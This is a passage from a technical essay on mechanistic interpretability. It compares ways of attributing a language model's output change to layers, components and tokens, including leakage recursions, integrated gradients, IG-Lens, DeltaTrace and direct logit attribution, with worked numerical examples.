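With more than one layer, the sum shows how much of the name enters the sentiment at each layer. In the two-layer network from the previous section, the first layer's Jacobian has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the second's has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). With Y = (1, 0), the leakage source is (0, 1) at the first layer and (0, 2) at the second. Carrying (0, 2) back through the first layer gives (0, 6), because that layer triples the name coordinate. So R(0) = (0, 1) + (0, 6) = (0, 7). Of the 0.7 that the name contributed in that section's example, 0.1 entered the sentiment at the first layer and 0.6 at the second.

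We can also follow the difference itself forward. A difference that starts outside the concept subspace can cross into it at any layer, but it can't cross back, because each Jacobian maps U(l) into U(l+1). The product B(l) · d(l) is the effect on the output of the part that crosses at layer l. The terminal source accounts for the effect of the part still outside at the end.

### Through the concept or around it

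Chen, Liu and Cao interpret a leakage source as influence mediated by the concept, where the name changes the model's estimate of how favourable the review is, and that estimate changes the answer. They interpret a terminal source as a side channel, where the name affects the answer directly, regardless of that estimate. If this interpretation is right, repairing leakage would require a change at the layer where the name enters the sentiment estimate, while repairing a side channel would require a change in how the model computes its answer from the final vector.

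A model whose leakage and terminal sources cancel can pass a sensitivity test on the name and still be fragile. Suppose further training changes the output direction in the example from (1, −1) to (1, −0.5). The leakage source stays the same but the terminal source is halved, so the two no longer cancel and the output becomes sensitive to the name with weight 0.5.

Cancellation also misleads gradient methods in practice. Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching a component by multiplying the gradient at that component by the difference in its activation between the two runs. In *AtP* (2024), the method missed some important components because their direct effect on the output and their indirect effect through later layers had opposite signs and nearly cancelled in the gradient. Setting the gradient to zero at one downstream layer disrupts the cancellation. In two of the most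 significant misses that this corrected, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect. The median ratio among components with a direct effect was 0.77.

A contribution can also disappear in transport, even when no second source opposes it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in ordinary runs. In five of seven families of open models, each layer's addition tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Using the layer Jacobian, they found some directions that the next layer cancels completely and a smaller set that it reinforces. If a layer removes a direction from the stream, leakage sources above that layer cannot make the output sensitive to that direction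 below it.

### Normalisation, attention, MLP and residual wiring

Most current language models normalise the stream before attention and before the MLP. Each layer then consists of two blocks of the form x + F(x), where F normalises x and then applies attention or the MLP. The adjoint of each block turns A into A + J_Fᵀ A, where J_F is the Jacobian of F, so one part of the leakage source comes back along the skip connection and the other through F.

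Chen, Liu and Cao split the part from F further. They push U forward through the normalisation and then through the attention, which gives a concept subspace at each point along the way, and carry A back past these points:

- At the output of F, they set aside the part of A outside the concept subspace there. Together with the part from the skip connection, this is the share of the residual wiring.
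- The rest goes back through the attention. Whatever then lies outside the concept subspace at the attention's input is the share of attention.
- What remains goes back through the normalisation, and whatever ends up outside U at the block's input is the share of normalisation.

The MLP block splits in the same way. Each layer contributes eight terms, and the final normalisation and the terminal source add one each, so a model with 32 layers has 258 terms. When these terms are carried back to the input, they sum exactly to R(0).

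Normalisation can cause leakage even when no trained weight connects the name to the sentiment. A common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. If the stream is (3, 4), the divisor is 3.54 and favourability, the first coordinate, becomes 0.849. If the name coordinate rises from 4 to 4.1, the divisor rises to 3.59 and favourability falls to 0.835, because the vector is longer.

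Residual connections can also cause leakage. In the layer that copies favourability into the second coordinate, F does not use the name, but the skip connection carries the name into that same coordinate. There, its effect on the output is indistinguishable from that of the copied favourability. The skip connection accounts for the whole leakage source of (0, 0.5).

However, these labels can be misleading. Suppose the layer that adds the name to favourability does so with an MLP, and that there is no normalisation. This MLP doesn't respond to favourability, so pushing U through it gives only the zero vector. All of A is then outside the concept subspace at the MLP's output, and the rule assigns the whole leakage source to residual wiring, although the MLP did the mixing. If the MLP also responded to favourability with a weight of 0.001, the subspace at its output would be the first axis,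 and the rule would assign the same leakage source to the MLP. The sum is exact in both cases, but someone using the labels to decide which part to repair would choose the residual wiring in the first case and the MLP in the second.

### Choosing the concept subspace

Everything so far takes U(0) as given. Chen, Liu and Cao assume it exists and let it vary from input to input, but don't derive it. One precedent for this assumption is *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023), which divides a language model's representation space into a concept subspace and its orthogonal complement. It follows the hypothesis that some linear subspace contains all the information about a concept, which researchers have tested on grammatical concepts such as verb number and gender.

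We could define U(0) by the model's own answer, as the input direction that moves the logit difference. That direction is λ(0), so R(0) would be zero by definition and the name could never count as a problem. The individual sources could still be nonzero. For the layer that adds the name to favourability, with Y = (1, 0), U(0) would be the diagonal, the leakage source (−0.2, 0.2) and the transported terminal source (0.2, −0.2). These sources cancel exactly, but only because of how we chose U(0), so two opposing sources don't always indicate two opposing mechanisms.

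The subspace therefore has to come from somewhere else, for example from people's judgements of which edits change a review's sentiment. Even then, perturbations perpendicular to U(0) must leave the sentiment unchanged, so its members are gradients of whatever computes the sentiment. But the recursion carries them forward through the layers as if they were displacements of the stream. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers routinely treat gradients and displacements as the same kind of object because software stores both as lists of numbers of the same length. The two transform differently under a change of coordinates, and converting one into the other requires an inner product.

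Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it out can be almost perpendicular, unless both have lengths close to 1. Suppose that rewriting a review to be more favourable moves the stream along (1, 0), while the model computes sentiment as the first coordinate plus twice the second. If we take (1, 0) as U, a change along (0, 1) counts as irrelevant, yet it changes the computed sentiment twice as much as an equal change along (1, 0). The recursion then counts some ordinary sensitivity to sentiment as leakage.

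### Small changes and whole names

Like any calculation with Jacobians, the recursion is reliable only for small changes. If a layer added the square of the name coordinate to favourability, its Jacobian at a name coordinate of 0 would show no leakage, but changing the coordinate from 0 to 1 would raise favourability by 1.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured this error for attribution patching by comparing the gradient estimates with actual patching in models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure was the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. When they swapped the names in a sentence that the model had to complete with the correct person's name, the error was between 15% and 22% in five models. On factual questions, where they replaced one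 word with a random one, it was between 42% and 69%.

Most of the error came from how later layers respond to the change. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This matters for leakage because R(0) is also a derivative taken through every later layer.

As a result, gradients can badly misrank individual components. In GPT-2, an attention head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by gradient, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

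Zhang and Wang correct the first-order estimate by adding the second-order term, if necessary in several small steps between the two activations. On the name-swapping task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, five steps reduced the error from 19.8% to 3.5%. On factual questions, the same model's error fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%. They also divide the size of the second-order term by the first-order estimate to get a warning score. In one Pythia model, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

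For a single pair of names, a simpler check is to run the model on both reviews and compare the actual change in output with R(0) · d(0). If the two differ greatly, the layer-by-layer division of R(0) does not divide up the swap's actual effect.

### What counts as perpendicular

R(l) is the part of the sensitivity perpendicular to U(l), so it depends on the inner product. Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. Any invertible linear change preserves the dimension of a subspace, but angles and perpendicularity stay the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

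The total R(0) depends only on the inner product at the input, but its division into leakage and terminal sources also depends on the inner product at every later layer. For example, suppose we describe the output of the layer that adds the name to favourability by the coordinates (favourability minus name, name). The network is the same, but the layer's Jacobian is now the identity, so the layer has no leakage source. The output direction (1, 0) becomes (1, 1), whose second coordinate is a terminal source. The output is as sensitive to the name as before, but the influence that went through the concept now bypasses it. For Y = (1, −1), the new output direction is (1, 0), and both of the cancelling sources disappear.

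Whether a zero hides two active sources therefore depends partly on the inner product. An experiment can settle the practical question without an inner product. If we delete what the layer adds to the stream, the output with Y = (1, −1) starts to fall when the name coordinate rises, in either description.

Sometimes a model's architecture makes the choice of coordinates arbitrary. RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and moving these gains into the next weight matrices leaves the model's outputs unchanged. This rescales the coordinates between normalisation and attention, which changes how the leakage source divides between the two but not their combined share. Yao and colleagues describe a more extreme case inside attention heads, which compare vectors called queries and keys. One can transform the queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys. They prove that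 no nonzero inner product on these vectors stays the same under every such transformation. These transformations don't change the residual stream, so the result doesn't rule out measuring angles there.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* that the Euclidean inner product doesn't fully capture the geometry of a model's representations, and they replace it with one derived from the representations themselves. Another alternative is the causal inner product, which corrects for the covariance of the unembedding vectors so that concepts that can vary independently tend to be perpendicular (*When Language Representations Interact*, 2026).

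This would suit names and sentiment well, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appeared. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that even random concepts are almost perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016, so finding two concepts nearly perpendicular is weak evidence for any particular inner product. Repeating the split with more than one inner product would at least show which sources depend on that choice.

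### Contextual decomposition, an earlier split

The idea of carrying a relevant and an irrelevant part through a network is older than the leakage recursion. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition for LSTMs, a type of network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running state. They write each state as

h = β + γ,

where β comes only from a chosen phrase and γ is everything else. An LSTM repeatedly multiplies quantities that depend on both the phrase and its context. Contextual decomposition expands each product and puts every term that mixes the two into γ. The network's S-shaped activation functions don't split neatly over a sum, so the method uses a telescoping sum, averaged over the possible orders. At the end, β gives the phrase's contribution to the output.

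Murdoch and colleagues tested this on sentiment classification. In a review containing "used to be my favorite", their method scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, whereas four earlier methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. They also compared single-word scores with the coefficients of a simple word-based classifier. The correlation was 0.76 on film reviews, against 0.72 for the best earlier method, but on Yelp reviews it was 0.52, below the 0.56 of one earlier method.

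This split starts from words instead of directions, so it needs neither a concept subspace nor an inner product. It also uses the actual activations of a run, so it isn't limited to small changes. But it needs a rule for interactions. Suppose a layer multiplies favourability by one plus the name coordinate, with favourability 2 and name coordinate 0.1. The output is 2.2, of which 0.2 exists only because of the name. If the name is the chosen phrase, the product goes into γ and the name gets a contribution of zero. The leakage source holds favourability at 2, so the output's sensitivity to the name coordinate is 2, and multiplying that by 0.1 gives the full 0.2.

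Jumelet and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, generalised this rule to let the researcher choose which interactions belong to the phrase. The result depends on that choice.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to transformers and allowed any starting split of any activation, such as separating its deviation from the average. In an attention head, the relevant part of the attention score is the product of the relevant parts of the query and the key. The method divides the constant terms in a linear layer between β and γ in proportion to their sizes.

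Hsu and colleagues' equations are exact, but they obtain γ at each step of the attention calculation by subtracting β from the true value, so the two parts would add up correctly whatever rule produced β. Better evidence for the rule comes from their comparison with circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks. Given one attention head from such a circuit and one from outside it, the method ranked the first higher about 97% of the time.

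## Exact sums for large changes, and the conventions they need

When a change is large, a first-order account leaves out curvature and interactions, as the linear sum did in the three-layer example. Curvature is easy to assign because it comes from a single change. An interaction comes from two changes, so any account that adds up exactly must have a rule, stated or not, for dividing the interaction between them.

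### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) starts with an example where the gradient at the input misses the whole change in output. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. Moving from a baseline of x = 0 to the input x = 2 changes the output by 1. Multiplying the change in x by the slope at the input gives 0, and using the slope at the baseline, which is 1, gives 2.

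Their method, integrated gradients, uses the average slope along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The contribution of input coordinate i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1.

The contributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. As α increases, F changes at a rate equal to the sum over all coordinates of (x_i − x′_i) times the slope of F in that coordinate. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and integrating each coordinate's term separately gives that coordinate's contribution.

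A computer has to approximate the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the true difference, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the sum and adding steps if the error is too large.

They used a black image as the baseline for image networks and all-zero embeddings for text. They showed example uses rather than accuracy scores, because every test they could think of mixed errors of the attribution method with errors of the model or with the effects of unnatural inputs. For one molecule that a network had classified as active against a protein, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. In a related network, several atoms had identical contributions despite being bonded to different neighbours, which led them to a flaw in its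 architecture.

Changing the baseline can change the contributions without changing their sum. Take f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each coordinate contributes 0.5. The baseline (1, 0) also has output 0, but x₁ doesn't change, so x₂ contributes the full 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the general point: "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

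### IG-Lens: adding up probability across layers

Integrated gradients divides a change among inputs. IG-Lens, which Nguyen developed to find the layers at which a model's answer becomes readable, divides the probability of one output token among layers. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model once and save the residual stream at one token position after each of several chosen layers.
2. Define a readout f that applies the final normalisation, the unembedding and the softmax to any such vector, and returns the probability of the chosen token.
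3. Draw a path of straight segments from a baseline vector (an average over the sequence) to the first saved vector, then to the second, and so on to the final one.
4. Integrate the gradient of f along each segment, and assign the result to the layer where the segment ends.

Integrating the gradient of f along a segment gives the value of f at the segment's end minus its value at the start, so the sum telescopes to the final probability minus the baseline probability.

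IG-Lens includes both the softmax and the normalisation in f, so it can work in probabilities instead of logits and does not need to hold the normalisation scale fixed.

Numerical integration would normally make the sum inexact, with an error inversely proportional to the number of steps. Nguyen avoids this by assigning each step the observed change in f instead of the gradient times the length of the step. The steps then telescope within each segment, as the segments do across layers. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 4 steps and 64 steps gave the same sum up to rounding. A single step would give the same sum, so the default method uses no gradients, only differences between successive readouts.

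For the token "is" in "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", layer 12 gets 0.03 of the probability, layer 13 gets 0.75 and layer 14 gets 0.19. Contributions can also be negative, as for "capital", where layer 14 lowers the probability by 0.08 and layer 15 restores it. The chosen layers in this example start at 12, so layer 12's share covers everything the first twelve layers did. Adding layer 6 could move some of that share to layer 6 without changing the total.

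Nguyen uses these numbers to derive an onset layer, the earliest layer by which a fixed fraction of the probability has become readable. The current version adds up absolute values, so a drop in probability counts as progress. Nguyen plans to replace it with a signed version that requires the running total to reach the fraction and stay there.

Nguyen proposes using ablation to test whether onset layers matter causally. If a token's onset is at layer 13, ablating that layer should lower the token's probability more than ablating any other layer. Nguyen reports no results for this test, so the question is still open. The test could well fail even though the sum is exact. Suppose layer 5 writes a vector that has no effect when read out directly, and layer 13 turns it into the answer. Ablating layer 5 would destroy the answer, but IG-Lens would give layer 5 a contribution of zero.

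### Inside a layer

Layer-wise integrated gradients (*LIG*; Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies integrated gradients at two boundaries within each layer, first from the token vectors to the output of each attention head, then from the head outputs through the MLP to the layer's output. Because these outputs are vectors, the method divides up a single number, the distance between the actual output and the baseline output. It then rescales the contributions at each boundary so that they sum to 1.

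A token's influence on the whole layer is its share in each head's output times that head's share in the layer's output, summed over the heads. Suppose the reviewer's name has a share of 0.5 in one head's output and 0.1 in another's, and these heads have shares of 0.2 and 0.8 in the layer's output. The name's share in the layer's output is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18. The composed shares of all tokens sum to 1, but so do the shares obtained by applying integrated gradients to the layer as a whole.

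Suzuki and colleagues compared the two in BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, by measuring the Euclidean distance between their lists of shares on 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, with 32 integration steps. The smallest average distance for any combination was 0.214 with the target token's own vector as the baseline for every token, and 0.769 with a zero baseline for the whole layer. For scale, two lists that each assign the full share to a different token are 1.41 apart. Suzuki and colleagues warn against ranking results across different whole-layer baselines, but even among combinations with the same whole-layer baseline, no distance was close to zero. The attention baseline mattered much more than the MLP baseline, which changed the distance by at most about 0.001.

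So the same layer has two complete splits with noticeably different shares. One likely reason is that each head's output is reduced to a distance. One coordinate of a head's output might come from the name and another from the word "excellent", and the MLP might use only the second. The composed shares would still give the name some of the credit, because they don't record which token supplied which coordinate.

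### DeltaTrace and the attention interaction term

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the coordinates separate. It measures how much the log-probability of a fixed response depends on certain tokens in the prompt. The model is run on the original prompt and on a reference prompt in which the end-of-text token replaces all of those tokens. The method then divides the difference in the response's log-probability, ΔF, among them.

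DeltaTrace works backward from the output like an ordinary gradient calculation, but it uses slopes that fit both runs. For a function of one number, it uses the secant slope, which is the change in output divided by the change in input. For the earlier unit that switches on as its input goes from −0.1 to 0.3, the slope is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so the switch becomes part of transport instead of a source.

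Attention needs another rule because two of its inputs can change together. A head's output is Y = PV, where P contains the attention weights and V the value vectors it reads. Let P₀ and V₀ be the reference values and ΔP and ΔV the changes. Then

ΔY = (P₀ + ΔP)(V₀ + ΔV) − P₀V₀ = P₀ΔV + ΔP V₀ + ΔP ΔV.

In the first term, the old weights read the changed values. In the second, the changed weights read the old values. The third term is the interaction, and it is zero unless weights and values both change. DeltaTrace gives half of it to each:

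ΔY = (P₀ + ½ΔP) ΔV + ΔP (V₀ + ½ΔV).

The brackets contain the average weights and the average values of the two runs. Averaging two calculations, one that changes the values first and one that changes the weights first, gives the same result.

For example, suppose a head reads two tokens, each with a single number as its value. The weights go from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.4), and the values from (0, 1) to (2, 1). The output rises from 0.8 to 1.6. The three terms are 0.4 for the changed values, −0.4 for the changed weights and 0.8 for the interaction.

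| Rule | Changed values | Changed weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives at the reference | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Derivatives at the original | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Values change first | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Weights change first | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Equal split | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The derivatives give zero in one case and twice the actual change in the other. The last three rules give the correct sum, but the contribution from the shift in attention is positive, negative or zero depending on the rule.

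The attention weights come from a softmax over scores, and the slope for the softmax is a logarithmic mean. For a weight that goes from p₀ to p₁, this mean is (p₁ − p₀)/(log p₁ − log p₀), which is 0.364 for the first token and 0.577 for the second. Suppose the first token's score rose by 1.79 and the second's stayed the same. The average rise, weighted by the logarithmic means, is 0.69. The first weight's change is then 0.364 × (1.79 − 0.69) = 0.4, which matches its actual change. Subtracting the average is necessary because the weights must sum to 1, so raising one token's score lowers the other's weight.

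Every operation has a rule of this kind, which writes its output change exactly as a weighted sum of its input changes. Multiplying by the transposed weights carries the slopes backward, and at each step the products of the slopes and the activation differences sum to ΔF. This holds for the same reason that the inner product of sensitivity and difference is constant in the linear recursion, with secant slopes in place of Jacobians. At the input, each token's contribution is the inner product of its slopes and the change in its embedding.

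Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other attribution methods on Qwen3-8B, using 1,243 examples from 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. In one test, they masked the highest-ranked tokens in 20 steps and measured the area under the curve of the response's remaining log-probability. A lower area is better because it means the top-ranked tokens mattered most. DeltaTrace had the lowest area on 10 tasks. Its largest improvement over FlashTrace, a recent method that traces importance back from a long response, was on mathematics problems (0.232 against 0.349).

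FlashTrace did better on the three tasks that asked for several keys at once, scoring 0.352 against DeltaTrace's 0.429 when there were eight keys. On those same tasks, however, DeltaTrace's top 10% of tokens contained more of the annotated evidence, with 67% against FlashTrace's 46% when there were two keys. On HotpotQA, where an answer requires combining facts, DeltaTrace ranked all the supporting facts highly enough in 85.4% of cases. A method based on relevance propagation did so in 87.5%, a difference of one example out of 48. On Qwen3.5-9B, which mixes ordinary attention with a recurrent memory, DeltaTrace had a lower area than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks.

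These are good results for the method as a whole, but they provide little evidence about equal splitting, because none of the comparisons replaces it with another exact rule.

### Many splits are exact

Defining one part as the total minus the others always makes a sum exact, as in Hsu and colleagues' version of contextual decomposition. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) derives an exact sum over layers that includes a remainder for interactions between them, and calls the remainder "a definition, not a further claim".

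In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. They prove that for reasonably flexible models, such attributions can do no better than random guessing at questions about the model's behaviour near an input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output.

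If a model with one feature outputs 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1, any complete method, including DeltaTrace, must give that feature an attribution of 1. But the output could rise steadily between the two points and keep rising past the input, or it could climb to 2 halfway and be falling when it reaches the input. Raising the feature further would increase the output in the first case and decrease it in the second, so the attribution doesn't show which way the output would move.

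Completeness still has value despite the theorem. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. In the one-feature model, the attribution of 1 correctly describes the change from the baseline, though it doesn't predict the next change. Explaining which tokens account for a drop that has already happened is a different task from deciding what to edit. Even the first task requires a reason to prefer one exact split over another.

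### Symmetry

Equal splitting favours neither order of change. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) discusses a stricter version of this idea for climate simulations in which several conditions differ. It analyses the methods of Lunt and colleagues, who ask that the contributions add up to the total change, that they not depend on an arbitrary path, and that reversing the comparison only reverse their signs. In the attention example, if the values change first in both directions, their contribution is 0.4 going from the reference to the original and −1.2 going back. With the equal split, it is 0.8 and −0.8.

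This is a good reason to reject single-order rules, but several other rules remain. Integrated gradients gives the same equal split for one product of two quantities, but it can differ from averaging over orders on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, then point out that averages over many paths can do so too. Their example is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole change to x₁, while averaging over the two orders attributes half to each input. They call the choice between these methods "somewhat subjective".

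Splitting a change equally at every operation can also give unequal shares overall. Suppose a network multiplies three quantities that each go from 0 to 1. If it multiplies the first two and then the third, DeltaTrace's rule gives them ¼, ¼ and ½. If it starts with the last two, the shares are ½, ¼ and ¼. Integrated gradients gives ⅓ each in both cases, because it depends only on the function the network computes. This seems like a clear advantage for input attributions, but it is less clear for a layer-wise account, which is supposed to distinguish networks that compute the same function in different ways. Still, it is hard to see why the order of multiplication should make one factor twice as important as another.

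### Averaging

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, rewrite fourteen methods as different ways of dividing independent effects and interactions among input variables. They propose that each independent effect should go entirely to its own variable, and each interaction entirely to the variables involved in it. In their example, a classifier scores an image as a study room using 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book. When all three objects are present, the score is 5. Averaging each object's contribution over all orders of adding the objects gives the book 3⅔ and the desk and lamp ⅔ each. Removing one object at a time gives the book 5 and the others 2 each. These add up to 9 because this method counts the interaction three times.

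These principles rule out triple counting, but they don't require equal shares. Both single-order rules in the attention table satisfy them as well.

A more serious problem is that an average may not describe anything the model does. In the attention example, installing the changed weights in the reference run lowers the output by 0.4, and installing them alongside the changed values raises it by 0.4. Equal splitting averages these effects to 0, which neither experiment produces.

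Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Restoring one attention head in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, while corrupting the same head in an intact run lowered it by 0.294. They prove that the gap between two such measurements is exactly the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. The average, 1.43, is not the head's effect in either run. For groups of heads, even the sign of the effect can change. Ablating the heads outside the known circuit for this task lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. An equal split would give these heads a contribution of 0.18, making them look almost irrelevant.

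Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction separately, because its sign and size help identify what a component does. For instance, heads that duplicate one another tend to have negative interactions, while heads that have an effect only in combination with others have positive ones. Reporting the interaction separately seems better than averaging when it is large.

Its size depends heavily on the inputs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that it grows with the size of both changes and with the curvature of the later layers. In GPT-2 small, the two ways of patching ranked attention heads almost identically when the inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, with a rank correlation of 0.996. When the inputs differed more, the correlation fell to 0.15 on the name task in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 on a number-comparison task in GPT-2 XL. The convention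 may therefore make little practical difference for a review in which only the signature changes.

### Agreement with interventions

Experiments can test how a change is split into terms, but the result depends on how the terms are defined. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) splits the change in an attention score after an injected perturbation into a key term and a query term. Removing the key term changed the distribution of attention over the full context 3.08 to 7.06 times as much as removing the query term, and it had a larger effect on the model's answers. However, the key term is the change in the key multiplied by the query after the perturbation, so it includes the interaction between the two changes. The ablation confirms that this term matters more than the query term, but showing that the change in the keys matters more than the change in the queries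 would require a second ablation with the interaction moved to the query term.

A more thorough approach is to give up the sum and train for the intervention itself. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn to rank components so that keeping the top ones and replacing the rest with activations from a different input preserves the model's behaviour. They train for all sizes of the kept set at once. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores this ability, and their method reached 5.6 on its hidden test set, against 1.95 for the next best method. In their own comparison on the public test set, it significantly outperformed all the other methods they tested, including integrated gradients.

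The two approaches are closely related. Arora and colleagues prove that a single step of training gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients shifted by a constant, so the advantage comes from continuing to optimise. They also note that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply to their method, because its scores only provide an ordering and needn't add up to anything. These results are strong evidence against relying on an exact sum when choosing which components to keep or remove. But we can't use an ordering to work out how much of a 0.5 drop in the logit difference came from layer 3.

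Interventions also depend on conventions. *ICE* (2026) tested attributions on seven language models with two ways of removing words. On short reviews, the attributions scored better with deletion than with the other method, but on long reviews the reverse was true for most models. In 18 of 56 English setups with deletion, the attributions did worse than random rankings. Liang and colleagues' masking test replaces words with the same end-of-text token that defines DeltaTrace's reference prompt, so DeltaTrace's good scores on that test may not carry over to other ways of removing words.

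## Splitting a single run into what each component wrote

For a single run, we want to explain the output itself, such as the review's logit difference of 1.7. The final residual stream is a sum of terms, and the simplest account calculates how much each term contributes directly to the output.

### Reading each write at the output

Let u be the direction that the unembedding reads for the logit difference, and σ the number by which the final normalisation divided the stream in this run. Then

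logit difference = (u · h_0 + u · w_1 + … + u · w_L) / σ,

and layer l contributes u · w_l / σ. This is direct logit attribution, which follows from the 2021 description of the residual stream by Elhage and colleagues. Researchers still use it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) divides each attention head's term further among the token positions that the head read, which is possible because a head's output is itself a weighted sum over positions.

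In this split, every write is a source, and only the skip connections transport it, so it arrives unchanged. The total still includes a write's effects on later layers, but they count as part of what those layers wrote. Suppose layer 1 writes (0, 1), which contributes nothing along the output direction (1, 0), and layer 2 multiplies the second coordinate by 1.7 and adds the result to the first. Direct logit attribution assigns 0 to layer 1 and 1.7 to layer 2, although deleting either layer's write would remove the full 1.7.

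*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes this in terms from causal inference. The total effect of changing a component is the change in output when every later component can respond. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep their values from the original run, and the indirect effect is the change that passes through later components. With σ fixed, a component's contribution to the output, as read from what it wrote, is its direct effect relative to writing nothing. These direct effects add up to the output, but total effects need not, and in the two-layer example they add up to 3.4.

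McGrath and colleagues compared layers' direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. For most layers and prompts, deleting a layer also did less damage than the loss of its direct contribution alone would have done. Late MLPs tended to lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted that token was deleted. Other attention layers sometimes replaced part of the lost contribution too. In the extreme case, one layer writes x and a later layer writes the negative of whatever the first wrote. Direct logit attribution correctly lists both terms, but deleting the first write doesn't change the output because the second disappears with it.

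*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) uses this kind of erasure to build misleading prompts for a four-layer model, in which later heads erase much of what one first-layer head writes. That head's output happens to align with the output directions of a few words, including "bottom", so the head scores highly for "bottom" on a prompt about a cupboard that ends "either on the top or on the". Feeding the head unrelated text did not change the measured logit difference, so the head's score did not depend on the prompt.

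*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. It selected 45 components by their direct effect and measured both the direct and total effect of each. Total effect followed direct effect "only somewhat". One head in layer 24 had a very large total effect, almost all of it through other heads.

Fixing σ is usually harmless. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) repeated its measurements by patching the direct path from each component to the logits, which lets σ change, and the results differed only in magnitude. The exception is a group of neurons described in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). They write in directions that the unembedding maps close to zero and act mainly by changing the scale of the whole stream. For some of them, the direct effect with the scale fixed was a small fraction of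 the total effect.

### Biases as sources

An alternative is to push credit back through the later layers until it reaches something that no earlier layer produced. In a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, each layer is linear once we know which units are on:

h(l+1) = M(l) h(l) + c(l).

The constant c(l) comes from the layer's biases, which are learned numbers it adds regardless of its input. The recursion has the same form as the one for differences, with the state replacing the difference and the biases as sources. Unrolling it gives the output as the input times the gradient with respect to the input, plus the sum of each bias times the gradient with respect to that bias. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) introduced this split for image classifiers.

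They apply it to 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the function from the integrated gradients example. At x = 2, the outer bias contributes the whole output of 1, and the input and inner bias contribute 0. At x = 0.5, the input contributes 0.5, the outer bias 1 and the inner bias −1, which sum to the output of 0.5. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 would attribute the whole output to the input at both points.

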